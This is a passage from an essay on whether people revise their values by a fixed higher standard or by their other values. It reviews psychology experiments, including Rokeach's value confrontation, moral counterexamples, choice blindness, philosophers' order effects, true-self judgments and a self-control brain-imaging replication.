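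In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had. He had a child, became boring and was happy. She asks who is to judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. On the composed view, he can judge the choice by whatever he cared about both before and after, such as being happy. But if he had cared more about not being boring than about being happy, his earlier self could reasonably reply that happiness didn't make up for becoming boring. Derek Parfit gives a stronger case, in which a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and lose his ideals, and asks his wife to regard that loss as the end of him. He does not intend to let the later landowner judge whether the change was an improvement.

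Many small changes can add up to one of this size. Over thirty years the student might come to value accuracy more than being moved, then the company of experts more than that of her old friends, and finally her own standards more than anyone's company. Her values at the time could give her a good reason for each change. At fifty she might play superbly, despise amateurs and never dance. The eighteen-year-old who signed up for the class would be appalled by her. On the composed view, neither of them has to be mistaken. A defender of the fixed view can say that one of them is, but would have to name a standard they share and show which life is better by that standard.

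## What experiments show about how people revise values

Psychologists can look for standards that people keep while their other values change, though experiments cannot settle whether the fifty-year-old musician or her eighteen-year-old self has the better values. Most of the relevant experiments had other purposes, so they provide only indirect evidence about the fixed and composed views.

### Showing students a conflict in their values

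In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University tried to change students' values by making them dissatisfied with themselves. Several hundred students ranked eighteen values, including freedom and equality, by importance. Rokeach then showed some of them that students at their university, on average, put freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested this ranking meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that students who supported civil rights tended to rank equality higher than those who did not. A control group ranked the values without seeing any of this.

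More than a year later, the students who had seen the figures still ranked equality higher than they had at first, while the control group had changed much less. Some months after the session, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, invited the students by letter to join, and those who had seen the figures were more likely to accept.

Rokeach (1971), in *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior*, contrasts his method with two more common ones. Other psychologists got people to act against their attitudes, or told them that people they respected disagreed with them. Rokeach pointed out inconsistencies that his students already had but hadn't noticed. Other psychologists usually looked for a clash between two beliefs or attitudes, which differed from one situation to the next, but Rokeach thought the clash that mattered was always between a person's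 self-conception and their view of their own behavior. For example, a student who thinks of himself as fair-minded sees that he has ranked equality near the bottom, feels dissatisfied with himself, and moves it up.

Rokeach assumed that people are always concerned with their self-conception, and his experiments did not test this assumption. If he was right, this concern would look like a fixed standard, since it would drive every change in values. But it does not determine which values a person should change. A student who prided himself on being tough might have looked at the same figures and felt no dissatisfaction. Even if everyone wants to think well of themselves, what they need to believe to do so depends on their other values.

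The change has other possible explanations. In a thesis on the procedure, McLellan distinguishes three kinds of information the students received: their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. The students may have followed the experimenter's opinion, since his interpretation made it fairly obvious what he thought of people who ranked equality eleventh. Or they may have wanted to resemble the civil rights supporters. Conformity to the average student is less likely, because the average student ranked equality low. Politeness to the experimenter wouldn't easily explain why students joined the NAACP months later. But some students may have thought about equality for the first time in years and found that they cared about it. They would then have changed their rankings out of concern for other people, without needing to feel dissatisfied with themselves.

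### A single counterexample

Rokeach's students faced a conflict between two values and may have used their self-conception to judge them. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied a simpler conflict between a principle and a judgment about one case. Most people agree that in matters of life and death we should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". But almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five dying patients.

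In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. For one group, the last story was the organ transplant case, and for the other it had nothing to do with morality. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the principle, using a slider without numbers to make their answers hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again. Among those 67, people who had considered the transplant agreed with the principle less than the others. The gap between the two groups' averages was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay, which psychologists would call medium to large.

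A second experiment, which 117 people completed, gave the same result. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person who had not read about the transplant had a 67% chance of agreeing more strongly with the principle than a randomly chosen person who had read about it, where 50% would mean no difference. So people seem to have revised the principle without prompting. About two thirds of participants in each experiment did not return for the second part, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did.

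This is much like the adjustment in reflective equilibrium, and it fits the composed view, since people used one moral judgment to correct another. A defender of the fixed view can answer that a standing desire for consistency made them do it. Horne and colleagues think people value coherence, but they did not vary how much their participants valued it, so we can't tell from the experiments whether coherence is a fixed standard or an ordinary preference. A desire for consistency also would not explain why people became less confident in the principle instead of deciding that the transplant was acceptable.

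Some participants may never have changed their values. Horne and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people may not at first have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing someone. If so, they learned from the transplant case what the principle implied, and they may have cared about saving lives as much as before. Results after a six-hour delay are also weak evidence of whether they felt differently a year later.

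### A semester of moral philosophy

In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) studied people who had more time to reflect. They followed 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 who were not. At the beginning and end of the semester, the students gave their opinions on twelve controversies that the course covered, such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty. They also said how far each opinion rested on intuition or emotion, and how far on deliberation.

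The philosophy students' opinions moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did. The philosophy students also came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition than the others. The students who deliberated more became more confident, but they didn't change their minds more. The students who changed their minds tended to be those who had come to rely less on intuition, especially if they had relied on it heavily at the start.

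How much a person trusts her intuitions is close to a standard of revision, because it affects which opinions she keeps. If the students' reports were accurate, this standard changed within a few months. That is evidence against the idea that *all* standards of revision are fixed, but the fixed view requires only one that is. The students may have cared about consistency all along, and learned to distrust their intuitions because these conflicted with each other.

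The evidence also has ordinary weaknesses. The students chose whether to take the course, although those who took it did not differ systematically from the others in their initial opinions or open-mindedness. The link between relying less on intuition and changing one's mind was small. Half of the philosophy students had weekly discussions about how intuition can bias people, but these had almost no effect, so it isn't clear what in the course made the difference. Oktar and colleagues also had to rely on the students' own accounts of what their opinions were based on, and people can be badly wrong about that.

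### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to show how wrong people can be about their own moral views. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing another version underneath. Two of the statements they were about to discuss now had the opposite meaning, but their ratings stayed the same. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly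 agreed that it should.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers found that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the reverse of their original opinion at least once.

People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. Political activists noticed reversed statements about current issues more often than reversed general principles.

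These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people constantly check their opinions against a fixed standard and notice when one is wrong. If the people in the park had such a standard, it often had no effect even when they read the reversed statement aloud. It might have had an effect if they had been making a serious decision. The survey also made them think that the reversed opinion was their own, and someone who values consistency would try to defend an opinion she thinks she has just expressed. So the desire for consistency that seems to have led people to correct their principles in the transplant experiments may have led people in the park to defend the wrong ones.

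Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end, so we don't know whether the new opinions would have lasted. Some evidence suggests that the effect goes beyond what people say. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that when researchers in similar experiments swap the option people chose for the one they rejected, people may prefer the rejected option more strongly a few seconds later. That would fit the conjecture that people infer their values from their own past behaviour. But a shift seen after such a brief interval doesn't show that a basic value can change as easily.

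### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether people with more practice at moral reasoning have steadier standards. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment, which tested whether philosophers do better when encouraged to reflect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the *switch* case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other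 case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it, or by dropping a person in front of it through a trapdoor. Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering each question, and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case.

When the switch case came first, 24% of participants thought that diverting the boxcar and pushing the hiker were morally equivalent. When the hiker came first, 45% did. The effect of order was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and no smaller for people who took time to reflect or for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases before the experiment. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% judged their two cases equivalent when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

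Wording also affected participants' choices. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one in four chance of saving everyone. In problems of this kind, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, but 79% did when the same options described how many would die.

These effects did not carry over to principles as reliably. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of the others. This doctrine implies that killing someone as a *means* of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the later experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, so the earlier result did not replicate. But the cases philosophers read did affect their opinion of another principle. When asked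 to compare harming someone face to face with harming someone less personally, 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker said face to face was better, compared with 32% of those who had read about the trapdoor.

According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers. *Moral preference reversals* also reports, across six studies with 719 participants, that people's ranking of two acts can depend on whether they see them together. People who saw the acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. People who saw both together thought the opposite.

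The order effects are experimental evidence for the worry that reflective equilibrium is path-dependent. They do not rule out a fixed standard, since people might apply the same standard carelessly. But if philosophers have a fixed standard for these cases, it doesn't prevent the order of the cases from changing their judgments, even when they have a professional interest in being consistent. Some of them may have been responding sensibly to something in the order or wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave this open, though they doubt one such explanation, that people understand "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200.

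### Where observers find the true self

People readily say that an addict's real self wants to stay sober. Their opinion of drugs might explain this just as well as Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires does, so it may not show that common sense supports the hierarchy.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested which of these matters. In their first study, 130 people read about someone who had changed for the better, such as a neglectful father who now looked after his children, or for the worse. They said whether the new behaviour came from the person's "true self", meaning the deepest part of his being, or from things he had learned from society. People were more likely to credit the true self with good changes than with bad ones. In the second study, 201 liberals and conservatives tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own political values.

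The third study compared feelings with beliefs. One example was a Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Newman and colleagues found that people who disapproved of homosexuality were less likely than others to see his attraction as part of his true self. If people always identified the true self with a person's considered beliefs, their own views of homosexuality would not have made this difference. People tended to identify the true self with whatever seemed morally good, whether the man's conduct came from his feelings or his beliefs.

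Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They report each effect on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the effect accounts for. When people had to choose between the two selves, the effect in the first study was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original. The political effect in the second study was 0.35, compared with 0.04. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the third study, so the evidence for the comparison of feelings and beliefs is weaker.

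Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) discuss a similar pattern in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*. Observers' opinions about whether someone values a thing depend partly on whether the observers think that thing is good. Colleagues who disapprove of ambition may therefore say that the surgeon values her patients deep down, while colleagues who admire ambition may say that the hospital taught her to feel concern for patients.

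These studies examine how people judge others, so they provide no direct evidence of how anyone revises her own values. The surgeon could have a fixed standard even if her colleagues were bad at identifying it. But the studies weaken an argument for the hierarchy. When people call the higher-order desire the real one, we can't infer that they do so because it is higher-order.

### Self-control in the brain

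A separate part of the brain that restrained people's ordinary desires might look like physical evidence of a separate level. In 2009 the neuroscientists Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel seemed to find something like this when they scanned the brains of dieters choosing between foods that differed in taste and healthiness. Activity in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, rose and fell with how much people wanted each food. In people who showed good self-control, this activity reflected both taste and health, but in the others it reflected only taste. When people successfully resisted a tasty but unhealthy food, activity increased in a second region, on the upper left side, called the *dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*. Hare and his colleagues concluded that the second region affects how much long-term goals influence activity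 in the first.

Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 people and 50 foods. They confirmed that activity in the first region follows how much people want a food, whether or not they are exercising self-control. In the 15 people with good self-control, it also reflected how healthy the food was, and in the other 65 it did not. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the original paper had not reported a test of it.

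The result for the second region mostly failed to replicate. People with good self-control did not use it more than other people when they resisted temptation, and if anything they used it less. Scholz and colleagues found a difference between successful and unsuccessful self-control only when they followed the original method, which picks the single point in the region where that difference is greatest for each person. When they averaged activity across the whole region, the difference disappeared. The original method also found the difference in white matter, which is mainly the brain's wiring and should not show one. This suggests that the method can produce the effect by itself.

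The psychologist Elliot Berkman and his colleagues have proposed that self-control is an ordinary choice between options with different values. As Scholz and colleagues describe their model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the weights can vary between people, situations and times. For food, we could write

V = w₁T + w₂H

where T is how tasty the food is, H is how healthy it is, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose a cake scores 9 for taste and 1 for health, while an apple scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the cake is worth 7.4 and the apple 5.6, so the dieter eats the cake. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the cake is worth 4.2 and the apple 6.8, so he eats the apple. He resists the cake without any separate power that overrules his desires.

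The replication fits this model better than the view that one region regularly controls another. But the model does not explain why the dieter's weights change. A defender of the fixed view could say that a separate standard sets them, while a defender of the composed view could say that they depend on whatever else the dieter cares about that day, such as a photograph of himself at the beach. Nietzsche's account of drives is also compatible with both views.

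Even if the original result had fully replicated, it would not have shown that anyone has a fixed standard of revision. A dieter who turns down cake already values his health, so he is acting on one of his values rather than deciding which ones to have. And a brain region could help people pursue whatever goals they have at the time. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021) reports that different goals changed how both regions responded to food. When activity in the first region still reflected taste while people tried to focus on something else, the second seemed to compensate. But this compensation was associated with effects that did not outlast the effort. If the surgeon could resist the rare cases only while she concentrated on doing so, she would have controlled her ambition without revising it.

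### Why slow change is weak evidence of a separate level

Some values seem to last, but they may not be the standards by which people judge the rest. Rokeach thought that people have thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values determine the attitudes. If so, we might expect the values to change more slowly than the attitudes. But equality and freedom are first-order values rather than standards for revising values, and a value on which many attitudes depend may be hard to change only because a person would have to change so much else.

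In another example, the average opinion of Princeton students who did not take moral philosophy did not change significantly during the semester on any of the twelve controversies. Some students may have changed their opinions in opposite directions, leaving the average about the same. But even if every student had kept the same opinion about the death penalty, that would not have made the opinion a standard for judging their other values.

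Values can also change at different rates without belonging to different levels. Suppose the surgeon's concern for patients weakens by 1% a year and her enthusiasm for opera by 20%. After twenty years, about 82% of the concern (0.99²⁰) and 1% of the enthusiasm (0.8²⁰) remain. The concern will look like a permanent part of her and the enthusiasm like a phase, though both weakened by a constant percentage each year. She may have kept the concern because she sees patients every day, and lost interest in opera because the local theatre closed.

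To get better evidence, researchers could measure a suspected standard, such as how much people care about consistency, and then use a procedure like Rokeach's to change one of those people's first-order values. If people who came to care more about equality also changed how much weight they gave to consistency, that would support the composed view. If they gave it the same weight and still used it to decide which values to keep, the fixed view would have passed a real test. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with other values, because someone's concern for consistency could easily survive a change in her view of equality but weaken after she had children.
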